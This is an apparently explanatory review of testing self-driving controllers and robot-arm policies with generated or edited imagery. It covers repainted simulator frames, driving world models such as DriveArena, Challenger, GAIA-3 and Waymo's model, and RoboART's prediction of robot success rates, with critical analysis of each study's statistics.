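The four lane-keeping networks were DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which are convolutional networks of similar age, and a newer vision transformer. Convolutional networks process an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods, whereas a vision transformer uses attention to relate distant parts of the image directly. Each network was tested under nine conditions with each of three editing methods, making 108 runs. There were 600 failures: the cars left the lane 519 times and hit something 81 times.

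The published results are very uneven when totaled by method. The last column shows failures under the simulator's own weather and lighting settings.

| Network | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement | Simulator's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 | 8 |
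| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 | 31 |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, the method whose images people found least realistic and the validator rejected most often. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the odd look of the images may mislead the networks, and that the images are further from the training data. These explanations call for different responses from an engineer. A network that fails because night is unfamiliar needs night images in its training data, but a failure caused by a strange texture that InstructPix2Pix leaves on the asphalt will not occur with a real camera.

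The vision transformer's results are some evidence that the roads were usually drivable. In the three unfamiliar conditions with instruction editing, it failed 24 times, while the other three networks failed 74 to 80 times each. If the roads had bent the wrong way throughout, all four networks should have left the track about equally often. This comparison, like the one Boreiko and colleagues made between detectors, doesn't rule out an artefact that affects only some networks.

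Under the same conditions, Epoch failed 80 times in three runs, yet its steering changed much less abruptly than usual, with a relative jerk of 0.41 where 1 is normal. Smooth steering with so many failures may mean that Epoch was no longer responding to the road at all. The transformer steered far more abruptly than usual, with a relative jerk of 3.40.

Eighty failures in three runs also show that a run continued after a failure, so the total counts incidents rather than separate faults. A network that can't drive in a dust storm fails again at nearly every bend. Epoch failed in 87.5% of the track's 40 sectors under these conditions, which suggests one general weakness rather than dozens of difficult bends.

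The transformer's results are also the easiest to trust, because they hardly depend on the method. Refinement, which produced the most realistic images, exposed 46 failures, and instruction editing, which produced the least realistic, exposed 49. For DAVE-2, refinement exposed 4 failures and instruction editing 107, so almost all the evidence of its weaknesses comes from instruction editing.

When the team retrained the networks on a mixture of original and repainted images, failures under the simulator's own settings fell by 35.2% on average.

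### Twenty times more than what?

Baresi and colleagues state that their method revealed 20 times more failures than the simulator's own conditions. The figure comes from dividing 600 failures by the 31 in the last column, which gives 19.4. The 600 failures come from 108 runs, but the study doesn't give the number of runs that produced the 31.

The repainted runs averaged 5.6 failures each. This average can't be compared with the baseline without the missing number. The rows below are based on the assumption that the runs were of equal length.

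| Baseline runs per network | Baseline runs in total | Failures per baseline run | Advantage of repainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.9 | 2.9 times |
| 9 | 36 | 0.9 | 6.5 times |
| 27 | 108 | 0.3 | 19 times |

The claim holds per run only if each network drove 27 baseline runs. The simulator offers rain, snow, fog and several times of day, so fewer than ten runs seems more likely. If each network drove four, inpainting and refinement, at about 2.7 and 2.6 failures per run, produced only slightly more failures per run than the simulator's settings did.

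A better argument for repainting is that it found failures in new places. No network failed in more than 17.5% of the track's sectors under the simulator's settings. Epoch failed in 52.5% of the sectors with inpainted images of the unfamiliar conditions, though DAVE-2 failed in only 12.5%.

### Roads that always grip

Repainting leaves the tyres' grip unchanged, so a car that crosses a sandy road in the desert images still has the grip of dry asphalt. Excluding rain and snow prevents the worst mismatches, but it also leaves out the conditions that many engineers would want to test first.

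In a closed-loop test, the exclusion may be stricter than necessary. A rule like DeepRoad's no longer holds if the correct steering angle changes, but the oracle here only checks where the car ends up. A tester could therefore repaint the road with snow and lower the friction in the simulator to match. Choosing a friction value that suits the snow in the picture would be the hard part.

### City traffic in CARLA

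The four networks only steer along an empty track. The team ran a harder test in CARLA, the more detailed simulator that also supplied the images for RBT4DNN. The controller was InterFuser, then one of the highest-scoring systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. It uses three cameras and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with a laser, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes.

City driving depends on more than the road, so the inpainting also preserved pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. The validator checked each of these classes separately, again with a threshold of 0.9. One student repainted all three camera views to keep them consistent.

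InterFuser committed no infractions in ten scenarios without repainting. Under the nine repainted conditions, it ran 25 red lights and collided with three vehicles. If the team ran each scenario once per condition, these 28 incidents come from 90 runs. At that rate, ten runs would produce about three incidents on average and none at all about 4% of the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the lack of infractions without repainting.

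Some of the red-light infractions may be caused by the repainting. The validator compares the shape of a traffic light, not its colour, so a student could turn a red lamp grey or orange and the frame would still pass. InterFuser would then drive through a light that was red in the simulator but not in its camera image. Protecting the lights during inpainting doesn't prevent this because the student redraws them. Saving the frames just before each of the 25 infractions and checking the lamps' colour would show whether this happened.

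The LiDAR data came straight from the simulator, so it stayed consistent with the preserved road and vehicles. This gave InterFuser clean LiDAR data throughout, whereas a real dust storm would scatter the laser as well as affect the camera.

Repainting three larger images per step also takes longer. Refinement took over 11 seconds per step, which lengthened a single run from 16.6 minutes to almost eight hours. With the student, repainting took 82 milliseconds per step and the run took 19.9 minutes, 20% longer than without repainting.

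### Faster generators and steadier video

Diffusion models have since become fast enough to run inside the loop. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a distilled diffusion model that processes more than 80 frames per second in CARLA, about as fast as the CycleGAN students. The driving policy runs at only 10 steps per second, so the model adds no delay to the control loop. The model is meant to improve driving in fog and glare rather than to test it, but a similarly fast model could be used for testing.

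*RealWeather* (2026) deals with flicker by changing the weather in a whole driving video at once. It can add or remove bad weather, change day to night, and handle fisheye cameras. Recorded video suits an open-loop test, but in a closed loop the next frame doesn't exist until the controller has acted, so a generator can keep each frame consistent only with past ones.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) combines CARLA, a diffusion model and a GAN much as Baresi and colleagues do, but to make adverse-weather data. It replays the same traffic in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness to get exactly matched images. The diffusion model then makes them more realistic and adds snow, which CARLA doesn't have.

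### Repainting the simulator to look like one real street

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Stocco's group, uses the same split between physics and images for a different purpose. It rebuilds a real street inside CARLA from a recorded drive. CARLA handles the physics, and the images come from Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, fitted to photographs, that can be rendered from new camera positions.

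The test street was 450 metres of residential road in Munich, with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. A version of DAVE-2 steered a Volkswagen along it at 20 km/h, then drove a reconstruction of the street in the CARLA simulator, with and without repainted camera frames.

| Images | Failed runs | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| Gaussian splatting | 0 of 3 | 100% |
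| CARLA's own | 3 of 3 | 20 to 23% |

A tester relying on CARLA's own images would have reported three failures that didn't happen on the road. None of the three runs with repainted images failed, although the car still drove a somewhat different line from the real runs. It was outside their driving corridor for 67% of the way, by about half a metre on average when outside. Three runs without a failure are also weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

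Given this result, some of the 600 failures in the Udacity tests may reflect the change from computer graphics to photographs more than the change in weather. The Munich network had presumably learned from real images, since it could drive the real street, and CARLA's graphics were unfamiliar to it. The networks in the Udacity tests learned from simulator images, so even a perfectly realistic picture of a sunny afternoon would be unfamiliar to them. A fairer test would use repainted frames with a controller trained on real images.

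Gaussian splatting takes no text prompt and reproduces the street as the camera recorded it. A tester who wants the same street at night needs to record another drive or use a generative model.

### Unfamiliar scenes without a generator

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) build the unfamiliar scenes by hand inside CARLA. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair shows a standard CARLA situation, and the other has the same place and traffic with one thing changed. There are 17 kinds of change, such as a deer crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales blocking both lanes. CARLA renders every object from its own 3D model, so the images always match the scene and none are invalid.

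Each changed route is paired with one matching baseline route, which also provides the comparison that the count of 600 lacks. The team ran every model with three random seeds. To confirm that the changed routes were solvable, they wrote a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data, and it succeeded on 95.3% of those routes.

| Driver | Input | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes |
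|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | Full simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across all seven learned models, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average. This is a relative drop, equal to about 15 percentage points.

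PlanT 2.0 uses no camera, yet its success rate fell the most. It had learned to rely on traffic cones to steer around roadworks, and when the team removed the cones but left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. Repainting camera frames could not expose this kind of failure, because it doesn't move or remove objects in the simulator.

The four strongest models also had much more trouble with new situations than with new appearances. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined success rate and driving score into a single figure for these models. It fell by 53.6% when the situation required unusual behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road, but by only 7.2% when the changes concerned the appearance of something the car had to brake for. Snow or stickers on a stop sign made no difference to three of the four. The benchmark doesn't cover the extreme changes in appearance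 that a text prompt can produce, such as a dust storm over the whole scene, so the two approaches find different faults.

Someone has to model each animal and obstacle in a hand-built scene, and the images still look like CARLA. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to real roads. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. The Munich network is a counterexample to the claim that it's necessary, at least for a controller that didn't learn to drive in CARLA, because it failed every run on CARLA's own images but completed every run on the street.

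## Driving inside a text-steered video model

The tests in the Udacity simulator and CARLA repaint frames that a simulator has rendered, so they require a 3D world that someone has modelled. Other systems generate the entire camera stream without rendered frames. In the published tests below, a conventional simulator still moves the vehicles, and the generator supplies only the images. Waymo, Wayve and other companies build video world models, which generate the next camera frames from past frames and the actions taken. In these models, the network may also determine how things move.

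### One cycle of DriveArena

*DriveArena* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) connects a traffic simulator to an image generator and lets UniAD drive. Each cycle covers half a second of driving.

1. The traffic simulator holds the position of every vehicle on a street map from OpenStreetMap, a free online map of the world. It sends the generator the road layout and a 3D box for each vehicle.
2. The program draws the lanes and boxes into the view of each of the car's six cameras.
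3. The generator combines these drawings with a text prompt (for instance, a rainy evening in Singapore), the frames it generated half a second earlier, and the car's movement since then. It produces six new images.
4. UniAD takes the images and plans the car's path for the next three seconds, as six points.
5. The traffic simulator moves the car along this path and moves the other vehicles, which react to it. If the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road, the run ends. Otherwise, the new positions become the layout for the next cycle, and UniAD plans again.

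Suppose UniAD steers left to pass a parked white van. In the next cycle, the van's box is closer and further to the right, so the generator has to draw the van larger and further to the right. The box fixes the van's size and position, but whether it still looks like the same van depends on how much the generator carries over from the earlier frames.

The prompt changes how the street looks but not the traffic. Yang and colleagues generated the same 30-second drive four times, with different prompts and reference images. The roads and vehicles followed the same layout each time, and each version kept its weather and lighting throughout.

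### Errors that carry over

Because each frame depends on the one before, a mistake in one frame can spread to later frames. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let E be the error in a frame, b the new error that each frame adds, and a the share of the old error that carries over:

E_next = a · E + b.

The DriveArena test routes take about two minutes each, or 240 frames.

| Share carried over, a | Error after 240 frames |
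|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 b |
| 1 | 240 b |
| 1.02 | About 5,700 b |

The error levels off if a is below 1, but if a is even slightly above 1, the error eventually grows until it ruins the images, however good the individual frames are.

DriveArena limits the build-up of errors mainly by giving the generator a fresh layout in every cycle. If the generator draws a lane line too far to the left, the next layout shows the line in the right place, so little of that error carries over. The layout does not correct colours, textures and buildings in this way. The generator keeps them steady by using the previous frame as a reference, which also passes on that frame's faults. During training, the reference was a real photograph from up to half a second earlier, but in a test it is the generator's own output, which can contain a kind of error that was absent from training. The team found that using several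 past frames as references made the video more consistent.

Using fewer denoising steps makes a video model faster, but usually makes its frames worse and its video less stable. In *DreamerAD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with a driving world model that needed 100 steps per frame. When they ran it with a single step, the video became blurrier with each frame. They retrained the model so that one large step has the same effect as two steps of half the size, and repeated this for increasingly large steps. The new model generates each frame in one step and runs about 80 times faster, and its video stays sharp.

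DreamerAD trains driving policies rather than testing them, but one of its precautions matters for testing too. World models trained on good human driving tend to hallucinate when the car does something very different, so DreamerAD keeps only candidate paths that end close to the human driver's end point, within 10 metres lengthwise, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees in heading. A tester can't restrict the car this way, because a failing controller by definition leaves the path of a good driver, so the generated video is least reliable when the failure happens.

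### UniAD and the first turn

Yang and colleagues scored UniAD's planned paths from 0 to 1. A path scores zero if it hits something or leaves the road entirely. Otherwise, its score rises with progress, comfort and time to collision.

| Images | Traffic | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Real nuScenes frames | Recorded | 0.910 |
| Generated from the nuScenes layouts | Recorded | 0.902 |
| Generated, open-loop | Simulated | 0.636 |
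| Generated, closed-loop | Simulated | 0.667 |

UniAD detected objects much less accurately in the generated frames than in the real ones, with a mean average precision of 16.1 compared with 38.0, so the generated images are not as good as real ones. The planning scores in the first two rows are still close because, as the team acknowledges, UniAD relies heavily on data about the car's own motion. On mostly straight roads, a planner can score well by continuing as before.

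In the closed-loop runs, UniAD completed only 13.7% of the route on average. The score of 0.667 does not reflect this because each run ended at the first crash or road departure, and the score averages only the driving before that point. UniAD drove fairly well on straight roads and mostly failed at the first junction where it had to turn. In one case it drove onto the central reservation, although it had recognised the shape of the road more or less correctly.

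The road layout, rather than the text, was therefore the immediate cause, since the study reports scores by route and not by prompt, and the other vehicles were not instructed to cause trouble. But the layout may have caused errors in the generated video as well as in UniAD's driving. Both models were trained on nuScenes, and the team notes that such datasets consist largely of simple straight driving, so sharp turns are unfamiliar to both. There are also no real photographs of these simulated drives to compare with the generated video. The score counts every collision as UniAD's fault, even if another car ran into it. With only four routes tested, the team calls the results preliminary.

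### Another car as the cause

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the traffic instead of the road. It takes a recorded nuScenes scene, picks one of the other vehicles at random and gives it a new, aggressive path.

A diffusion model trained on recorded trajectories generates a batch of paths, and a simple vehicle model computes how the chosen vehicle would move if it tried to follow each one. The program scores the results, penalizing paths that leave the road or hit anything and rewarding those that come close to the test car. It keeps mainly the best paths, adds noise to them, denoises them into new variants and scores those. After several rounds, it takes the best path and checks whether the recorded human driver could still have got through safely. If not, it discards the scene. Once a scene passes, MagicDriveDiT, since renamed MagicDrive-V2, turns it into video for six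 cameras.

The method produced 156 scenes with cut-ins, tailgating, sudden lane changes and vehicles in the blind spot. The team ran UniAD and three other camera-based driving models on them. For a fair baseline, they also generated video of the original nuScenes traffic with the same video model. The figures are the share of planned paths that collide with something, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

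| Driving model | Real video | Generated, original traffic | Generated, aggressive vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The last two columns come from the same generator, so most of the 7- to 19-fold increase in collision rate between them must come from the other vehicle's path. Xu and colleagues report larger increases for all four models because they compare with real video. They call the generator's own effect minimal. It is small compared with the effect of the traffic, but it raises DiffusionDrive's collision rate by about two-thirds.

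In one example, a car to the right of UniAD's vehicle tried to overtake. UniAD predicted that the car would turn right and failed to give way, possibly because cars in the right-hand lane usually turn right in its training data. This finding is useful because an engineer can look for the same wrong prediction in real recordings.

However, the test is open-loop, and some of the collisions may come from UniAD's usual planning error. On real nuScenes frames, its planned path differs from the human driver's by about a metre on average. That error hardly matters on an open road, but it counts as a collision when an aggressive car is half a metre from the human's path, even if UniAD detected the car and predicted its movement correctly. Checking the plans from the original traffic against the aggressive car's path would show how many collisions come from the narrower margin alone.

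The scoring matters more than the repeated refinement. On 20 randomly chosen scenes, the full method made UniAD fail on 6.17% of the samples. The failure rate was 3.49% without refinement and 0.13% without scoring.

### Corner cases in a closed loop

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, December 2025) presents a platform that combines an aggressive vehicle with a closed loop. The platform runs every scene twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles replay recorded traffic while the model under test drives, and the platform records the model's path. A prediction network then suggests 32 plausible paths for one of the other vehicles. The platform picks the one that scores highest against the model's recorded path, and the vehicle follows it in the second run.

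The score for a candidate path is

p · cʷ · e^(−v·J), with c = γ^(t − 1).

Here p is the probability that the prediction network assigns to the path, t is the time step at which the path would first hit the test car, and J measures how jerky the path is. γ lies between 0 and 1, so earlier collisions score higher, and w and v are the weights on collision and smoothness.

The formula can give an unlikely early collision a higher score than a more likely late one, as an invented example shows. Suppose γ is 0.9, w is 1, and two paths are equally smooth. The first has a probability of 0.30 and leads to a collision at step 20, so it scores 0.30 × 0.135 = 0.041. The second has a probability of 0.05 and leads to a collision at step 2, so it scores 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The platform selects the second, although a driver would have almost no time to react to it.

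The team tested UniAD and VAD on 500 recorded segments.

| Measure | UniAD, replayed traffic | UniAD, aggressive vehicle | VAD, replayed traffic | VAD, aggressive vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Share of route covered | 90.5% | 67.9% | 84.8% | 64.8% |
| Score for avoiding collisions | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Score for staying on the road | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

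The bottom two rows are good evidence that the other vehicle caused the additional failures. Collisions became much more common, while both models stayed on the road as well as before. If the generator had begun drawing the roads badly, the values in the last row should have fallen too. The comparison did not involve text, although the generator accepts prompts for weather and time of day.

It is less clear whether the driving models were at fault for the failures. Challenger discards a scene if the recorded driver could not have got through safely. Geng and colleagues describe no such check, and their score favours early collisions, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. Running a rule-based driver like the one in Fail2Drive on the 500 segments would show how many of them can be completed.

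Picture quality may also contribute to crashes. The generator's frames, made with 10 denoising steps, score better on the usual measure of realism than DriveArena's do with 20. But UniAD's detection score was 18.5 on generated nuScenes scenes and 37.9 on real ones. The team concludes from a case study that the aggressive vehicle was to blame, not the image quality. Both could contribute to the same crash if the vehicle cuts in and the generator draws it too poorly for UniAD to detect it in time. UniAD outputs its detections along with its plan, so a tester could check whether it had detected the vehicle before the collision.

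The driving models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a newer policy with 68 million parameters that uses only cameras and trains in under a day on a single machine with eight GPUs. Its training is designed to counter the copycat problem, in which a network learns to repeat its recent behaviour instead of responding to the scene. UniAD's dependence on the car's own motion looks like an example of this problem. A policy without it might do better in a generated world, or worse because it depends more on the images.

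### Text that arranges the traffic

In DriveArena, a tester who wants a busy junction has to find or draw one on a map. *ScenarioControl* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates the junction from the text as well, using a three-stage system.

First, a diffusion model turns a prompt or a dashcam picture into a layout of lanes and vehicles, 64 metres square. The model works on a list of objects and lane lines rather than pixels, and a small network estimates from the prompt how many of each to include. The model can also extend the layout beyond its edges. Next, a behaviour model moves the vehicles over time. Finally, the program projects the moving scene into the camera's view as a wireframe, and a video model with 5 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, turns the wireframe into video. A prompt can also set the look of the video.

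The training examples came from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. A vision-language model wrote about 500,000 captions for them using overhead drawings of the scenes.

The experiments measure how well the layouts follow their prompts, but not how well driving models perform in those layouts. One measure compares how well a layout matches its own prompt with how well it matches a random one. If it matches both equally well, the text has no effect. ScenarioControl did better on this measure than nine other ways of connecting the text to the scene.

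Text still gives only loose control over where vehicles appear. The team compared the positions of generated vehicles with those in the original scene, using distance limits of one to three metres. The average precision was 23% for prompts and 33% for dashcam pictures. The low figure for prompts is expected because a caption that mentions several cars at a red light fits many arrangements. A tester who needs a car exactly 12 metres ahead still has to place it by hand.

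A more serious problem is that about 20% of the layouts generated from text contained overlapping objects. A run that begins with two vehicles inside each other is invalid whatever the controller does. In a separate experiment, adding a penalty for overlaps during training lowered their frequency from 19.8% to 14.1%. A program can also find such scenes by comparing the boxes, without generating any video.

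When a prompt can change both the traffic and the weather, the cause of a failure is no longer obvious. Suppose a driving model crashes in a scene from the prompt "a van cuts in at a wet junction at dusk". The van, the rain and the light could each have caused the crash. ScenarioControl can generate different-looking videos of the same traffic, so a tester could keep the van's path and replace the rainy dusk with a clear noon. If the model no longer crashes, the scene's appearance contributed to the failure, but if it still crashes, the van's path or the layout was enough to cause one.

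### What the companies have shown

Waymo (2026) announced a world model based on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce camera images and matching LiDAR data. Engineers can control the car's actions and the scene's layout, including traffic lights and other road users. They can also use text to control the weather, the time of day or the whole scene.

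The demonstrations include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a tornado, an elephant, and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Waymo also turns ordinary dashcam videos into simulations of what all of its own car's sensors would record. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the simulated drives match real ones, and no count of the failures they have uncovered. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and presents a more efficient version of the model for them.

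Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving systems, has released several models under the name GAIA. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates video for several cameras at once, set in Britain, the United States and Germany. Users control the video through structured inputs, such as the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the type of road. The model can also take a driving model's internal representation of a scene as input.

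GAIA-3 followed in December 2025, and Wayve presents it as a tool for evaluating driving systems. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and learned from ten times as much data. Wayve says early studies found that tests in GAIA-3 closely match real driving, and that the share of synthetic tests the company has to reject fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

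Neither claim comes with figures. A fall to a fifth could mean from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Close agreement with real driving can also mean little if most drives go well. If a car completes 99% of its real test drives, a simulator in which it never fails agrees with reality 99% of the time but is useless for finding failures. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to find out whether world models are suitable for safety evaluation.

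NVIDIA's Cosmos is a general world model that developers can adapt. According to Gao and colleagues, a version called Cosmos-Drive-Dreams received further training on driving data. It can generate scenes that follow detailed road maps and 3D boxes, extend a single camera view to several, and generate LiDAR data. These abilities don't yet show how a driving system's failures in generated scenes compare with its failures on the road.

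### When the physics is learned too

Baresi and colleagues kept the physics in a conventional simulator because a video model may generate a collision that real physics would not produce. A video model has learned what driving usually looks like but doesn't calculate forces. A car in its video might stop too quickly, pass through another car, or vanish behind a lorry and never reappear. There may also be no reliable record of where the objects are, so a person or another network has to judge from the video whether the cars touched.

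In Waymo's example of a counterfactual test, an engineer takes a recorded drive in which the car gave way and asks whether it could safely have gone first. The answer depends on how hard the other driver would have braked. The recording doesn't contain that reaction, so the simulation has to supply it. If the model was trained mostly on recordings of drivers who brake in time, going first will look safe.

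One way to answer this objection is to simulate the motion separately, as DriveArena, Challenger and the corner-case platform do. The simulator then detects collisions from boxes with known positions, so the objection no longer applies to the crash itself. However, the generated images may still not match the boxes. If the generator fails to draw a car that is in the simulator, a good controller will drive into it, and the test will record a false failure. UniAD's detection scores, which halve on generated images, suggest that such mismatches are common. As with repainted frames, a prompt for snow also doesn't change the tyres' grip.

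A second reply is to check the generator by recreating a recorded drive and comparing the controller's output on the generated video with its output on the original. The middle column of the Challenger table reports this comparison, and the check works well there. But a planning score alone can be misleading. In DriveArena, UniAD's planning score stayed almost the same while its detections got much worse, so a useful comparison has to include outputs that depend on the images.

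Recordings also cover only the path the car took. On the corner-case platform, UniAD failed to complete 13.3% of the segments even without an aggressive vehicle, although a human driver had completed the originals. Some of these failures may be genuine, while others may be due to the images or to replayed vehicles, which don't react. If UniAD drives more slowly than the human did, a car behind it may follow its recorded path into UniAD's rear. Waymo argues that learned models have an advantage over reconstructions such as Gaussian splatting once the car leaves the recorded route, because a reconstruction has gaps where the camera didn't record. A learned model fills these gaps convincingly, but there is no recording to check whether it fills them correctly.

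Only a comparison with real driving tests the images, the motion and the other drivers' reactions together. It is also the most expensive check, and dangerous situations require a test track with dummies. Wayve's early studies apparently make this comparison, so the missing figures are especially regrettable.

### A search can find the simulator's mistakes

A failure search makes all of these problems worse. Suppose a generator makes an error that causes a false failure in one scene out of 1,000. Someone who tests 100 random scenes has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. An automated search through 10,000 scenes will encounter about ten, and because it keeps the scenes in which the controller fails, all ten end up on the list of failures. A search that uses the failures it has found to choose new scenes may then concentrate on scenes like these.

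*When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small, deliberate changes to the map and box inputs of a driving world model can change what appears in the video, for example by adding or removing vehicles, with little loss of picture quality. Such changes would rarely arise by chance, but a search that adjusts a scene until the controller fails could find similar ones, because it cannot distinguish a hard scene from one that the generator draws wrongly. The altered videos look normal, so good picture quality does not rule out these errors.

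Challenger's main search scores paths by geometry alone, before generating any video. This is meant to save computing time, but it also means the search can't favour scenes that the generator draws badly. The corner-case platform also compares only paths, but the first path comes from a drive on generated images. If a badly drawn lane line made UniAD swerve in that first run, the platform will pick an aggressive path to match the swerve.

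Another of Challenger's experiments is more vulnerable to flaws in the generated video. Xu and colleagues kept only the scenes in which one driving model had failed, then ran the other three models on them. The others also failed in a substantial share of these scenes, which the team takes as a sign that the models share weaknesses. But because the scenes were selected after the video was generated, those with a blurred or missing car were more likely to be kept. A missing car would mislead all four models, so a shared failure could equally come from the video.

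Generating the same scene again would help distinguish the two explanations. If the driving model also fails with new seeds and with a second generator trained on different data, an isolated drawing error is unlikely. Scenes where it fails with only one generator are also worth keeping, as a list of things that generator can't yet draw.

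## Predicting robot-arm failures from edited images

A lane-keeping test can compare the steering angle with a correct one or check whether the car stays in its lane. But a robot arm can reach for a toy along many different paths, so no single motion is correct for a given image, and only the whole attempt shows whether the arm picks up the toy. Engineers therefore set up each condition on a real table and count successes over many attempts, which is slow and expensive.

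In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict those success rates from edited photographs, without running the robot in the new conditions. Their Google DeepMind method, RoboART, applies to visuomotor policies, which are robot controllers that map camera images to arm movements. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses as an opponent would, and predictive red teaming also estimates how much each weakness reduces performance.

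These weaknesses are hard to predict by intuition. One of the team's policies had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many places on the table. Its success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the table was raised or lowered by a few centimetres, but stayed roughly the same when a person stood close by. One might have expected the person to matter more, since the policy had trained on such varied object positions.

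### From an edited photograph to a success rate

RoboART needs the policy, its training images and its success rate under normal conditions. It then works in five steps.

1. Google's Imagen 3 edits the first camera frame of recorded episodes according to a written instruction, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the mat. The team made 100 edited frames for each condition.
2. Imagen makes four versions of each edit. A vision-language model (VLM) compares them with the original and picks the best, or rejects all four. It receives a shortened instruction, because the full one made it reject many acceptable edits.
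3. The policy processes each edited frame, and the program measures how far the result lies from those for normal training frames. This distance is the anomaly score.
4. The program sets a threshold from the scores of normal frames that the policy did not train on.
5. The share of edited frames above the threshold is the anomaly rate, and the predicted success rate is one minus the anomaly rate.

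The score in step 3 uses the policy's embedding φ(o), a list of numbers that the policy computes from the camera images, the arm's position and the chosen target before it generates a movement. The program finds the k training frames with the most similar embeddings and averages their distances:

s(o) = (1/k) Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ)) ].

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a familiar scene scores close to zero. If the five nearest frames lie at distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, the score is 0.04. A person beside the table would greatly increase a distance measured in pixels, but if the policy has learned to ignore the background, its embedding hardly changes and the score stays low.

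The threshold τ depends on the normal success rate R and the number n of held-out normal frames:

τ = the ⌈(n + 1) · R⌉-th smallest score.

With 100 normal frames and a success rate of 65%, (n + 1) · R is 65.65, which rounds up to 66. The threshold is the 66th smallest score, and 34 of the 100 frames score above it. If 80 of 100 frames edited to show blue light score above it, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

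This way of setting a threshold is called conformal prediction, and it guarantees that a new normal frame has at most the intended 35% chance of scoring above the threshold. The new frame is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order of scores, and 35 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance is about 34.7%.

However, the guarantee applies only to normal frames, and it doesn't connect high scores with failed grasps. If all of the policy's failures under normal conditions came from slippery cans, the program would still flag about a third of the normal frames, and many of those might show toys that the arm would pick up without trouble. The threshold makes the share of flagged frames equal the share of failed grasps under normal conditions, but only trials on a real robot can show whether the two shares stay close under blue light.

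### Twelve conditions on a real table

The team used one arm of a two-armed robot, with one camera overhead and another on the wrist. The arm had to grasp blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit on a pink mat. The team tested two policies, both of which use diffusion to generate arm movements instead of pictures. The plain diffusion policy outputs one second of joint movements at a time. The hybrid policy can also output a single target position and let a conventional motion planner choose the path to it. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 normal trials.

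The twelve conditions were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue mat; a black or white trash can; a laptop; a candle; a person close to the table; and a different table height. The team ran each policy at least 20 times in each condition, more than 500 trials in total. They also repeated the predictions with real first frames from those trials instead of edited ones, to test the anomaly score separately from the image editor.

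| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited frames, rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited frames, mean error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real frames, rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real frames, mean error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

RoboART correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would perform well with added objects and the person, less well with coloured light and mats, and badly at the new table height.

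A success rate measured over 20 trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/20), where p is the true rate. This is 0.11 for a true rate of 50% and 0.07 for 10%. Even perfect predictions of the true rates would show a mean error of about 0.05 to 0.09 in this experiment, and the hybrid policy's 0.10 is hardly worse. Majumdar and colleagues also describe 0.19 as roughly within the noise, which would be fair for a single condition, but chance is very unlikely to produce a mean error that large over twelve conditions.

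An error of 0.19 is also high enough that a constant guess might beat it. If the true rates were spread evenly between 10% and 65%, guessing 37.5% for every condition would give a mean error of about 0.16, including sampling error. But a constant guess could not rank the conditions, which RoboART does fairly well. An engineer deciding which conditions to test first on hardware needs only the ranking.

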